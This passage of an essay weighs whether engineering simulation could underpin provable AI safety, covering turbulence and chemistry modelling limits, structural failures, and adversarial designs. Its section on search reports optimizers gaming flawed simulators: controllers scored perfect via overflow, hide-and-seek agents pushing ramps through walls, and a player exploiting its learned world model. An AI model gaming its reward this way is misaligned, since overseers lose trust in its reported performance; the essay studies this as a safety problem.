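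Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the large eddies directly and uses a model only for eddies smaller than a grid cell. Near the aircraft's surface, the important eddies are tiny, so most LES of aircraft is *wall-modelled*, meaning it uses a formula for friction instead of computing the eddies nearest the surface. Hybrid methods use RANS near the surface and LES further out. Direct numerical simulation, the most detailed method, computes every eddy and needs no turbulence model.

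A more detailed simulation isn't always more accurate. Spalart (2012) compared four calculations of the drag on a blunt body, for which experiments gave a drag coefficient between 1.15 and 1.25. A steady two-dimensional RANS calculation gave 0.78. Letting the flow vary with time gave 1.73, a larger error, because the calculated eddies still could not break up in the third dimension. RANS reached 1.24 only when the calculation included both time and the third dimension, while a hybrid method gave 1.26.

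### The price of computing every eddy

The amount of computation that direct simulation needs depends on the Reynolds number, Re = VL/ν, where V is the speed, L is the length of the surface along the flow and ν is the air's kinematic viscosity, about 1.46 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s. The higher the Reynolds number, the smaller the smallest eddies are compared with the wing. The example wing averages about 4.2 metres from front to back, so its Reynolds number at stall speed is about 16 million.

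Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, worked out how many grid points it takes to simulate the boundary layer on a flat plate. They let the spacing grow with the size of the local eddies. If the spacing is five times the size of the smallest eddies in each direction, the main term for a plate of length L and width b is

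N ≈ (0.019/125) × (b/L) × Re^2.05

The wing has two surfaces, each about seven times as wide as it is long, so N is roughly 1.3 trillion. By their other formula, the computer would need about 260,000 time steps to simulate air crossing the wing once, which takes less than a tenth of a second in reality.

Spalart's 2012 talk put direct simulation of a Boeing wing at 10²⁰ points, nearly a hundred million times Yang and Griffin's 1.3 trillion. Part of the difference comes from the grid. In an earlier estimate, Choi and Moin kept the finest spacing through the whole boundary layer and found that the number of points grows as Re^2.64. A tenfold rise in the Reynolds number then multiplies the points by about 440, compared with 113 for Yang and Griffin. Yang and Griffin also assumed a flat, smooth plate with no slats, flaps or separated wake, so their figure is surely too low for a real wing about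 to stall.

Researchers have used the Frontier supercomputer to simulate turbulence in an empty box with 35 trillion grid points, so an argument about AI safety should not assume that direct simulation of a wing will always be out of reach. Such a simulation would still be far from modeling individual air molecules, because each grid cell near the wing's skin would hold about a trillion of them.

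Forecasts of how much computing simulations need have also been too high. In his talk, Spalart estimated that large-eddy simulation of a wing would need 10¹¹ grid points, and he expected Boeing to start using it in 2045. *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* (Goc, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021) reports wall-modelled simulations of a Japanese model airliner in landing configuration that each took less than a day. On the finest grid, with the wind tunnel's walls included, the simulations predicted the highest C_L to within 0.03, which is about how closely the tunnel's measurements repeat. The model's Reynolds number was about an eighth of the example airliner's, so this wasn't yet a simulation of a full-size aircraft.

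Faster chips explain part of the surprise. Goc and colleagues also point out that earlier estimates did not specify which quantity had to be predicted. Predicting how the pressure fluctuates at each point on the skin takes a much finer grid than predicting the total lift, and only the lift matters for a stall speed.

### Measuring the lift coefficient

Engineers get figures like the 2.8 in the example by measurement, not simulation. They hold a scale model in a stream of air, measure the lift on it, and rearrange the lift equation to get C_L = 2L/(ρV²S). This is as close as engineering comes to full simulation, with air in place of a computer. The air goes through every eddy and molecular collision in real time, and engineers only have to record the force.

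A measurement on a model applies to the aircraft only if they have the same shape, the same Reynolds number and the same speed relative to the speed of sound. The Reynolds number is the hardest of these to match. A one-twentieth scale model in ordinary air at the same speed has a Reynolds number of 0.8 million instead of 16 million, so its boundary layer can separate in a different place. Some tunnels compensate with compressed air or very cold nitrogen, which have a lower kinematic viscosity. Spalart's 2000 paper lists other differences, including the model's mounts, its surface roughness and the turbulence of the tunnel's air. A full-size wing usually performs better than the model, but he warned that the cases where it performs worse are very damaging for the manufacturer.

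Before an airliner carries passengers, test pilots measure the speed at which it stalls. They slow down by about one knot per second until the wing stalls, record the speed and weight, and repeat the test at other weights and flap settings. For each landing, the crew look up a speed based on these tests, so nobody has to predict the airflow over the wing.

When a process repeats under the same conditions, people only have to run it once, however slowly, and can use the result for decades. This addresses much of the argument about predicting events faster than they happen.

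The measured C_L applies only under the conditions of the measurement, which here include a clean wing. According to American aviation regulators, frost no rougher than coarse sandpaper can cut lift by 30%. That would raise the example's stall speed to almost 66 metres a second, leaving almost no margin at a normal approach speed of 67. Airlines spray the wing before take-off to remove the frost, so the measured C_L applies again and they don't have to compute the flow over every possible pattern of frost.

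### How large the errors are near stall

Since 2010, aerodynamicists have met at the High-Lift Prediction Workshops to test how well their programs predict maximum lift. Participants model the same wing, and the organisers compare the results with each other and with wind-tunnel measurements where these exist. Rumsey (2024), in *High-Lift Prediction Workshops*, reports that participation grew from 21 groups at the first workshop to 44 at the fourth, in 2022.

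The fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop took place in August 2024. Its *Committee Summary* (2024) gives the spread in lift coefficient (C_L) among the entries for three versions of a model airliner: one with slats, one with slats and flaps, and one with slats, flaps and engines.

| Method | Spread at a low angle | Spread near maximum lift |
|---|---|---|
| RANS | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| Hybrid of RANS and LES | 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
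| Wall-modelled LES | 0.02 to 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

These figures measure how far the entries differ from each other, not from the truth, and programs can agree and all be wrong. But the disagreement sets a lower limit on how wrong some of them must be. If the example airliner's C_L were uncertain by 0.47 in total, centred on 2.8, its stall speed could be anything from 52.7 to 57.3 metres a second. A spread of 0.19 would narrow that range to about 2 metres a second.

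RANS sometimes predicts the right lift only because its errors cancel. Rumsey describes calculations that matched the measured total lift near the maximum, even though they had too much separated flow on the outer wing and too little near the body. An engineer who trusted such a calculation and then moved the engines could easily get the wrong lift, because the errors might no longer cancel.

Leaving out small parts can also make a prediction wrong. Slats sit on brackets, and near stall each bracket can leave a wedge of separated air behind it on the wing. At the 2013 workshop, most of the entries without brackets predicted that lift would keep rising well past the real stall angle. So even a task model limited to the lift of one wing has to include the brackets. The starting point of a calculation can also matter, because a program that starts from undisturbed air sometimes settles on a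 solution with far too much separation and stays there.

Some of the disagreement came from programming. In 2017, only 6 of 19 programs reproduced the reference answer for a standard turbulence model on a simple test case. Five years later, all but two of the submissions did acceptably on a similar test. Most programs could then solve the equations acceptably, but the equations still included an approximate model of turbulence. The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *HLPW5 Group Discussion* (2024) concludes that RANS generally performs well where the flow is attached but isn't appropriate where the flow has separated over moderate or large areas.

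The better methods now predict maximum lift on the standard test aircraft to within about 5% of the measured value. Zauner, Sansica and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM*, got around 5% error with a hybrid method. *Aerodynamic Prediction of a CRM High-lift Configuration* (2024) reports less than 5% with a modified turbulence model, which shows that averaged methods can still be tuned to predict lift well on a known aircraft.

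NASA has made 5% its target because manufacturers would like to replace some certification flights with calculations. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting that reviewed the programme. Participants saw substantial improvement, especially in wall-modelled LES. However, they noted that nobody had yet shown that this method could predict a representative new design that researchers had not already used to check their programs. At low angles, it often does worse than RANS, which requires much less computation. They added that aircraft makers still encounter unexpected aerodynamic behaviour in flight tests.

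### Flow models that learn from simulations

The newest models are neural networks that predict the flow around new shapes in seconds, without solving the flow equations. Researchers train them on the results of hundreds or thousands of simulations.

These networks are very accurate on shapes similar to their training examples. *Ground-Wing* (2026) tests six of them on wings close to the ground, using 770 RANS simulations. The best has an average lift error of 0.85%. *BlendedNet* (2025) covers aircraft whose wing and body merge into one shape. Its network has an R² of 0.996 for lift and 0.987 for drag, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It is less accurate at points on the surface where the forces change sharply over a short distance.

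Stall is much harder to predict. In *HiLiftAeroML*, Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026) ran 1,800 large-eddy simulations of an airliner with its slats and flaps out, covering 180 slat and flap settings at ten angles from 4 to 22 degrees. Two networks trained on most of the settings predicted lift with an R² of 0.989 for settings left out of training. They also did well when the slats and flaps moved further than in training.

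But when the researchers trained the networks only on low angles and tested them on high ones, R² for lift fell to −2.9 for one network and −18.3 for the other. A negative R² means that always guessing the average would have been better. The error in surface pressure rose about tenfold, to 49% and 66%.

Extending a flap slightly further barely changes the airflow, but tilting the wing past its stall angle produces a kind of flow that was missing from the training data. A network can therefore predict a hundred test cases accurately and fail on the next. Its reliability depends on the type of flow in each case, which may not be obvious from the shape. The risk is greater when a designer has a computer search for the best shape, because the search can select one that scores well only because the network's prediction is wrong.

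More training data would help, but producing it takes a lot of computation. Shipps (2026), in *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range*, describes GeoPT, a method from MIT and Tsinghua University that first trains a network on 1.3 million easily computed examples of particles drifting until they stick to an object. The network then needs up to 60% less data from full simulations. However, a network that copies a simulation perfectly also copies its mistakes, so engineers still need wind tunnels.

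### Beams, finite elements and safety margins

Solid structures are usually easier to predict than airflow. Under normal loads, steel, aluminium and wooden beams bend in proportion to the load, so a small error in the load causes only a small error in the predicted bend.

A carpenter's bookshelf needs nothing more than beam theory. Suppose forty books weigh 32 kg together and stand along a shelf one metre long, 25 cm deep and 18 mm thick, resting on a support at each end. Beam theory assumes that any flat slice across the shelf stays flat as the shelf bends, so that the wood stretches along the bottom and shortens along the top. For an evenly spread load F on a shelf of length L, depth b and thickness h, the highest stress is

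σ = 6M/(bh²), with M = FL/8

This comes to 2.9 megapascals (MPa), and even a low grade of construction timber can take about 16.

Beam theory leaves out holes, corners and joints, where stress concentrates. A small round hole in a wide plate triples the stress at its edge when the plate is pulled. For shapes like this engineers use the finite element method. They divide the part into thousands or millions of small blocks, assume that the material moves in a simple way within each block, and solve for the movement of the blocks' corners:

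Ku = F

F lists the forces on the corners of the blocks, u lists the corners' movements, and K is the stiffness that relates the two. The answer can be badly wrong if the blocks are too large where the stress changes quickly, so a careful engineer repeats the calculation with smaller blocks and checks that the result stays the same. That check can't reveal a load or crack that was left out of the model.

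Real strengths and loads also vary. One batch of steel is weaker than another, and one winter brings more snow. Engineers describe the gap between them with the reliability index β. If the strength has mean μR and standard deviation σR, and the load has mean μS and standard deviation σS, then

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

For a strength of 200 ± 20 and a load of 100 ± 15, in the same units, the numerator is 200 − 100 = 100 and the denominator is √(400 + 225) = 25, so β is 4. If strength and load are independent and both normally distributed, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 3 in 100,000.

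The average part in this example is twice as strong as the average load requires, but that ratio alone doesn't determine the risk. If both standard deviations doubled, to 40 and 30, the ratio would stay the same, but β would drop to 2 and about 1 in 44 parts would fail.

The formula also covers only the variation that the engineer has included. Suppose the engineer's model overestimates the strength, and the true mean is 160 instead of 200. With the same standard deviations, the true β is 2.4 and the chance of failure is 0.8%, about 260 times higher than calculated. The engineer cannot detect this error from the calculation itself. The figure of 3 in 100,000 also depends on a part of the bell curve so far from the average that hardly anyone has measured it.

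Aircraft designers work out the limit load, the highest load they expect in service, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The structure has to carry the limit load without bending permanently and the ultimate load for three seconds without breaking. An airliner designed for manoeuvres that load it to 2.5 times its weight therefore has to survive a load of 3.75 times its weight.

In February 2006 Airbus bent the wing of an A380 upwards in a test frame in Toulouse until it broke. It failed at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load, slightly short of the required 1.5. Airbus described the result as within 3% of the target and strengthened the wing, and the aircraft was certified that December. The test is still good evidence for the method, because engineers had predicted the breaking point of one of the largest wings ever built to within a few per cent. It also suggests that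 most of the factor of 1.5 allows for rougher air than expected, wear and manufacturing flaws, rather than for errors in calculating strength.

### Three structures that failed

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 68 km/h. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had used the best theory of the time to calculate how the bridge would bend under traffic and a steady sideways wind, and it could have withstood a much stronger steady wind. But his model left out how the deck's movement changed the wind's force on it. As the deck twisted, the air pushed it further in the direction it was already turning.

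A simplified equation for the twisting angle θ shows why this is so dangerous:

Iθ″ + (c − a)θ′ + kθ = 0

Here I is the deck's rotational inertia, k is its stiffness, and c is the damping that removes energy from the motion. The term a is the energy the wind adds, which grows with wind speed. Any twist dies away while a is smaller than c, but once a is larger, even a tiny twist grows until something breaks, and making the deck stronger only delays this.

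Textbooks have often blamed the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on resonance, saying that the deck shed eddies in time with its natural rhythm. Billah and Scanlan pointed out in 1991 that the eddies would have formed about once a second, while the deck twisted once every five seconds. A wind-tunnel model showed the problem, which the designers could not have found by computing their own model more precisely. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington finished the wind-tunnel tests a few days before the collapse and proposed cutting holes in the solid girders or fitting curved panels to them, but there was no time to do either.

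Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a hollow concrete base. In August 1991 engineers were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger as a test when a wall cracked, and the structure sank and broke up on the seabed. The loss came to about $700 million. The engineers' finite elements were too coarse and badly shaped around the junctions between the concrete cells, so they underestimated the shear stress there by 47%. The true stress was almost 1.9 times the calculated one, more than a safety factor of 1.5 would have covered. They had also made some of the steel reinforcement too short.

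This was a failure of accuracy that better computing would have prevented. After the accident, engineers repeated the analysis more carefully and calculated that the base would fail at a depth of 62 metres; it had failed at 65. The physics in the original model was good enough, but the answer was wrong because nobody had checked whether using smaller blocks changed it.

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later. Tens of thousands of people crossed it on the first day, and the deck swayed sideways by up to 7 cm. The designers had allowed for the crowd's weight and the up-and-down force of footsteps, but they had assumed that the small sideways forces of many walkers would mostly cancel out.

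But people on a swaying deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further in the direction it is already moving. Arup's engineers, who had designed the bridge, tested it with growing numbers of walkers. They found that each person's sideways push was roughly proportional to the deck's sideways speed, so every extra walker cancelled a little of the bridge's damping. On one span the sway stayed small until there were about 160 people, then built up quickly. Researchers still disagree about whether walkers have to fall into step for this to happen.

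Arup fixed the bridge without having to predict how each pedestrian would walk. The company fitted dozens of dampers under the deck, which raised the damping from less than 1% of the critical level (the level at which a disturbed bridge returns to rest without swinging) to more than 15%. Arup tested the bridge with a crowd of 2,000 and reopened it in February 2002.

Other footbridges had swayed in the same way before 2000, and a few engineers had published the explanation, but the loads to check in the design codes most engineers used did not include the forces from people reacting to a bridge's movement. A finer mesh or a larger β cannot make up for a missing load, whether it comes from a crowd keeping its balance or from a container ship like the one that brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024.

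## Where approximate models of matter and machines fail

Engineers can predict when a steel beam will break because people have broken thousands of pieces of steel and recorded the results. A chemist who wants a new catalyst, battery material or drug has no such records to look up, so she has to make the substance and measure it, or calculate how its electrons behave. Critics of the comparison with bridges often start with chemistry because these calculations are much less reliable than beam theory.

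### Calculating chemistry from electrons

The Schrödinger equation determines how strongly atoms bond and which reactions can happen. Its solution, the wavefunction, gives a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. Suppose a program divides the space around a water molecule into a grid of 1,000 points, ten in each direction. The molecule has ten electrons, each of which could be at any point, so the wavefunction takes 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ numbers. A second molecule on the same grid raises this to 10⁶⁰, and a third to 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these numbers repeat because electrons are interchangeable, but the total grows exponentially even without the repeats.

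Most chemists therefore use density functional theory, or DFT. It replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons near each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on this grid however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is in principle enough to determine the lowest energy. In practice, a DFT program treats each electron as if it moved independently in the average field of the others, then adds a correction, the exchange-correlation functional, for what this leaves out, such as the way electrons avoid one another. Nobody knows the exact functional, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations, much as aerodynamicists choose a turbulence model.

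Small errors in energy cause large errors in predicted reaction rates. The rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy barrier the molecules must cross and RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate more than fivefold, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it about 160-fold. Chemists say a method has "chemical accuracy" if its error is below 1 kcal/mol. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* that the choice of functional can change the predicted rate of ammonia synthesis by a factor of up to 100.

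The best-known failure of DFT concerns the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a crystal cannot have. The gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) compared functionals on 15 materials. The simplest one, LDA, gave gaps that were too small by 1.41 electronvolts (eV) on average, and the widely used PBE gave gaps that were too small by 1.18 eV. A blue LED has a gap of about 2.7 eV, so a calculation with LDA's average error would predict that it emits infrared light. This is partly because DFT finds the lowest energy for a fixed number of electrons, whereas the band gap depends on how the energy changes when the crystal gains or loses one.

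Hybrid functionals, which calculate some of the interaction between electrons explicitly, can reduce the average error to about 0.4 eV. That is still enough to predict that the blue LED will be green. The GW method is usually more accurate, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, while that of simple DFT grows with the cube. Suppose that with 100 electrons DFT takes a minute and GW takes 100 minutes. With 1,000 electrons, DFT takes 17 hours and GW takes almost two years. GW predictions can still be off by around 10% for crystals as simple as zinc oxide.

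An early plan for guaranteed safe AI called for a world model that would "only" need to cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it. A researcher with years of practical experience in quantum chemistry objected to the "only". The researcher pointed out that nobody can reliably calculate whether a material will be a superconductor, and that simulating the quantum motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide takes days on hundreds of processor cores. A very capable AI might design a machine that depends on an effect too small for the usual approximations to capture, and then nobody could check the design by simulation.

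The same researcher thought the plan could still work if people forbade the AI to run experiments, had it write recipes and predictions instead, and tried the recipes in sealed laboratories. That seems sensible, but the safety would then come from the sealed laboratory rather than from a proof.

### What machine learning has improved

In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network called Skala to calculate the exchange-correlation energy. The current version was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which came from wavefunction calculations that require far more computation. On a standard collection of 55 groups of chemistry tests, its weighted average error is 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best of the common hybrid functionals. Skala also takes less computation for large molecules,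 because ten times as many electrons take about 1,000 times as long, compared with 10,000 times for a hybrid.

Skala reaches chemical accuracy on one important test, with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol in the energy needed to pull apart all the atoms in each of 183 small molecules. But a low average error on these molecules doesn't guarantee a low error on others. For the relative energies of different cages of 60 carbon atoms, Skala's average error is 8.16 kcal/mol, more than three times that of B3LYP, a hybrid functional from the 1990s.

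Skala's training data contained molecules and single atoms but no crystals. Pototschnig and colleagues tested it on crystals, where no one had shown that it worked. It did surprisingly well on some tests. For 13 forms of ice, its binding energies differed from the best available calculations by an average of 0.28 kcal/mol per molecule. Its average band-gap error was 0.43 eV, about as good as the better hybrids. However, in all ten solids where the team tested atomic spacing, it put the atoms too close together, by about 1.6% on average. The team suspects that the lack of crystals in the training data is part of the reason.

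The accuracy for ice also depended on describing the electrons in enough detail. With a smaller set of mathematical functions to represent them, the average error was 5.1 kcal/mol, about eighteen times larger. This is the same kind of error as the one from the coarse mesh that led to Sleipner A's sinking, and using a more accurate physical theory would not have prevented it.

Abdallah and colleagues included solids and metal surfaces in the training data for their own learned functional, then tested it on an old puzzle. Carbon monoxide molecules settle on top of single platinum atoms, but the usual simple functionals place them in the hollows between atoms. The new functional placed them correctly, even after the team removed all the data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training set.

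For larger systems, researchers leave out the electrons and train a second kind of network, a learned force field, to predict the force on each atom directly from the positions of its neighbours. *Aluminum solidification and nanopolycrystal deformation via a Graph Neural Network Potential* (2026) describes million-atom simulations of this kind, and in 2023 Albert Musaelian and colleagues simulated the shell of an HIV particle in water, a system of 44 million atoms. But as Luise and colleagues point out, a force field that learns from DFT inherits DFT's errors, and it can also add its own. In 2022 Xiang Fu and colleagues found that the networks with the smallest errors in force didn't always produce stable simulations.

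All this has made calculation a better guide to which materials are worth making, but it hasn't produced an upper limit on the error for an untested material, which a guarantee would need. Even if the average error is 0.43 eV on 15 known crystals, the error on another crystal could be larger.

### Can anyone derive the freezing of water?

Omohundro argues that people already know the fundamental physics of everyday life. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything that happens at energies below about 10¹¹ eV and away from extremes such as black holes. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 eV, well below that limit. If Carroll is right, every engineering model approximates laws that physicists have already written down.

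One critic offered to bet against this, and argued that it would be little help anyway. Nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts about friction or turbulence, so nobody would notice if it were wrong about them. Physicists use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and often take the numbers in them from measurements of the thing they are modelling. Engineers then build things much stronger than the calculation requires, to suppress the effects it leaves out. The critic gave the example of someone who knew all of fundamental physics but had never seen ice. That person would have no idea how water freezes under pressure, where it takes exotic forms such as ice VII.

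A defender of Omohundro who had worked in molecular dynamics answered that the laws could determine the freezing point even if nobody could calculate it. On an imaginary computer of unlimited power, a simulation of the Standard Model with no adjustable constants would give the right temperature. The defender went through the steps:

1. Quarks form protons and neutrons. Supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton from the theory of quarks.
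2. Protons and neutrons form nuclei. An oxygen nucleus has 16 of them, too many for that calculation, so physicists switch to a simpler model of the nucleus.
3. Only nuclei, electrons and light now matter for water. Experiments on simple systems have confirmed the theory of these to about one part in 100 million.
4. Chemists approximate that theory to simulate many molecules at once.

Each step leaves something out, but physicists usually know what it is and why it doesn't matter. For instance, they leave out the gravity between water molecules because it is far too weak to affect freezing.

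The defender also considered the more awkward possibility that researchers keep adjusting their approximations until the answer comes out right. The band gap is evidence against this. Researchers knew for decades that DFT made the gaps too small, and they could easily have added a correction. They mostly rejected such corrections and kept publishing gaps they knew were wrong.

Several teams have calculated the melting point of ice with DFT, and their results partly support each side. In 2009, Soohaeng Yoo and colleagues found that ice melts at about 144 °C with PBE. Pablo Piaggi and colleagues got 39 °C in 2021 with a newer functional called SCAN. Bingqing Cheng and colleagues came within a few degrees of the true value in 2019, using a hybrid functional and a learned force field. Nobody had fitted these functionals to the melting point, so the defender is right that physics can produce the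 answer. But Cheng's team chose its functional partly because earlier work had shown that it describes liquid water well. Someone who had never seen water would have had theoretical reasons to prefer the hybrid, but couldn't have been sure that its error was a few degrees rather than forty.

Ice VII is also still hard to model accurately. Pototschnig and colleagues gave their program the crystal structure of each form of ice, so it did not have to predict that ice VII exists. Of the energies they calculated relative to ordinary ice, ice VII's had the largest error.

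The critic and the defender disagreed less than it seemed. The defender's claim was about what the laws of physics determine, and he said he probably agreed with the critic about proofs of safety. Such proofs require someone to do the calculation on a real computer and to know how far to trust each approximation.

### Metal chips in a factory

In a factory, the trouble usually comes from things nobody thought to model, even when the physics is familiar. A former manufacturing worker described a robot that loaded parts into an automatic cutting machine. The machine shaved chips of metal off each part, and coolant from a hose washed the chips away. When the hose pointed in certain directions, chips piled up in the wrong place over several hours until the robot could no longer put the next part down properly. Vibration could move a correctly positioned hose, or somebody could bump it during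 an inspection.

To predict this by simulation, engineers would have to calculate how the chips fly off and where the coolant carries them. Both depend on the metal and on the shape and wear of the cutting tool. The engineers would also need to know when a colleague will bump the hose. A model of the robot's arm accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre would not help.

One reply is that the simulation doesn't have to match the factory exactly. Engineers can train a robot's controller in thousands of simulations with different friction, wear and vibration, so that it copes with the whole range. The former worker thought this was a reasonable way to train a controller but doubted that it could verify a machine's design. That doubt seems justified, because varying the friction doesn't add a hose to a simulation that has none. A camera that detects piles of chips would probably be cheaper than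 any of these simulations.

### Designers who want the bridge to fall

So far the errors have been accidents. It is a different matter when somebody looks for them on purpose.

Omohundro proposed that engineers write their rules for building bridges in Lean, a computer language for checking mathematical proofs. An AI could then deliver each design with a proof that it follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. The critic thought a designer who wanted it to fall could, without much difficulty, find a design that obeys every rule and still collapses.

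The Tacoma Narrows Bridge suggests the critic is right. A saboteur in 1938 who knew which effects of wind the accepted theory left out could have submitted the bridge's actual drawings, with a valid proof that they satisfied that theory.

Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He still thought the proofs would be worth having, because people now often have to take an expert's word that a design follows the rules. For stronger protection, he suggested defining what a class of adversaries can do and then proving, one region of possible actions at a time, that no action in the region causes harm.

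Another critic doubted that anyone could choose the right model for such a proof, citing the container ship that lost power and hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. Proving from a circuit diagram that the ship keeps its power is trivial, because a generator on the diagram never fails. The proof is impossible at the level of basic physics, and any model in between covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Omohundro replied that engineers can't prevent every physical failure, but can put limits on how likely failures are and how much damage they do.

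### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A designer can run into the same problem without bad intentions. Suppose a company has 1,000 designs for a beam, each with a true strength of 100, and a model that predicts strength with random, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If the company picks a design at random, the prediction will be right on average. But the largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, so if the company picks the design with the highest predicted strength, the prediction will be about 132 for a beam whose true strength is 100.

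Searching does help if some designs really are better. If the true strengths also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 around an average of 100, the winning design has a predicted strength of about 146 and a true strength of about 123 on average. The company gets a better beam, but half of the predicted improvement is error.

A model's rare, large mistakes are more dangerous when a computer searches through many designs. Suppose the model leaves out one way a design can break, and so badly overrates one design in 10,000. An engineer who tries ten designs has a 0.1% chance of trying one of these. A computer that tries a million will find about 100 and rank them all near the top. Testing the model on 100 random designs would have a 99% chance of missing the problem. So a safety margin that is large enough for the designs people usually draw may be too small for the one a search selects.

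Computer scientists have many times seen optimization produce behavior that exploits a simulator's errors. In the 1990s Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to produce controllers for a system that brakes aircraft after landing, and scored them higher for gentler forces. Some controllers braked so violently that the force was too large for the program to store, so the program recorded it as zero and gave them a nearly perfect score. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that some hiders in a simulated game of hide-and-seek had learned to push ramps through the arena's walls, which left the seekers with nothing to climb.

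In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs, then trained an artificial player entirely inside the imitation. The player survived for about 2,090 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random. It had learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing in the imitation but not in the real game.

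Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation more random, so that no trick worked reliably. The new player survived only about 920 steps in the imitation, but about 1,090 in the real game. Adding randomness can therefore make a faulty model safer to search, though they had to play the real game to learn how much to add.

Chemists face a mild version of the problem in every DFT calculation, because the program searches for the electron density with the lowest energy. Abdallah and colleagues first trained their functional on fixed densities, where its error was 3.20 kcal/mol. The error rose to 4.48 kcal/mol when the program searched for the density to which the functional assigned the lowest energy. One round of retraining on the densities found by the search eliminated the increase. This worked because they already had accurate energies for the molecules. For a new medicine or machine, finding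 the right answer may require an experiment.

### Replacing experiments with simulation

An AI that tried to design medicines or machines without a laboratory would be running this kind of search on a huge scale. Some people still expect it to work. They argue that a designer can choose things that are easy to predict. If the energy needed to break a certain chemical bond varies by 5% with its surroundings, a tiny machine that applies 10% more than the average will break it every time. The proofs that quantum calculations are hard concern the worst cases, which a designer doesn't have to build. The AI could also read all the experimental results that people have already published.

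This is a good argument, and human engineers do the same when they make a bridge stiffer than it needs to be. But it doesn't show that useful medicines or tiny machines will be easy to predict.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports the opposing argument from Understanding AI, that a simulation needs real-world data in the first place. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Skala is a partial counterexample, because most of its training data came from slower and more accurate calculations. Such calculations can sometimes replace measurements when the physics is known and the molecules are small.

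But those calculations describe ideal samples. The band gap of a particular block of silicon depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure. Nobody can work out from the laws of physics alone which impurities the block contains, so somebody has to measure them.

Scientists mostly use simulation to decide which experiments to do. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 candidate materials would work, and a simulation correctly passes 9 of the 10 but also wrongly passes 1% of the rest. The laboratory then has to test about 109 materials instead of 10,000. About 100 of those will fail, even though the simulation classifies about 99% of all candidates correctly. Luise and colleagues describe the same pattern in real searches for molecules and materials, where a large fraction of the candidates that reach the laboratory fail. Better functionals should reduce that fraction.

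A small amount of real data can also greatly improve a simulation. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly in a simulation corrected with measurements from real flights. Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions.

Longer plans are harder to carry out without any experiments. If a plan has five new steps and simulation gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole plan works on the first attempt 59% of the time. If the AI can see each failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, the plan works 95% of the time. But each first attempt is then an experiment, which takes as long as the chemistry or the cells require.

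How reassuring this is depends on the AI's goal. A reader of Understanding AI accepted that simulation alone can't solve many practical problems, but added that destroying things is far easier than creating them. For example, disabling a car takes much less knowledge of the road than driving it safely through traffic.

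## Proving limits and correcting errors instead of predicting outcomes

People often keep machines safe without accurately predicting what the machines will do. They prove that some quantity can never pass a limit, or they let the machine drift slightly off course and correct it before the drift matters.

### A limit that needs no simulation

Omohundro gives the example of a mass on a spring. If x is the distance of the mass from its resting position, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring, then

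mx″ = −kx

A computer could simulate this step by step, but there is a quicker way to find out how far the mass can go. With v for its speed, its total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy changes at the rate v(mx″ + kx). The equation of motion makes the bracket zero, so the energy stays the same for ever. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can't be more than E, which gives

|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

If a mass on a spring has 2 joules of energy and the spring has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the mass never moves more than 0.2 m from its resting position, however long it oscillates. This limit doesn't depend on how heavy the mass is, so nobody has to weigh it.

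A careless simulation would do worse. Suppose the mass is 1 kg and the program uses the simplest method, which holds the speed and force constant during each hundredth of a second. Each step then adds 1% to the energy. After one simulated second, the energy is 2.7 times its correct value, and the simulated mass can swing out to 0.33 m, farther than the real mass can go.

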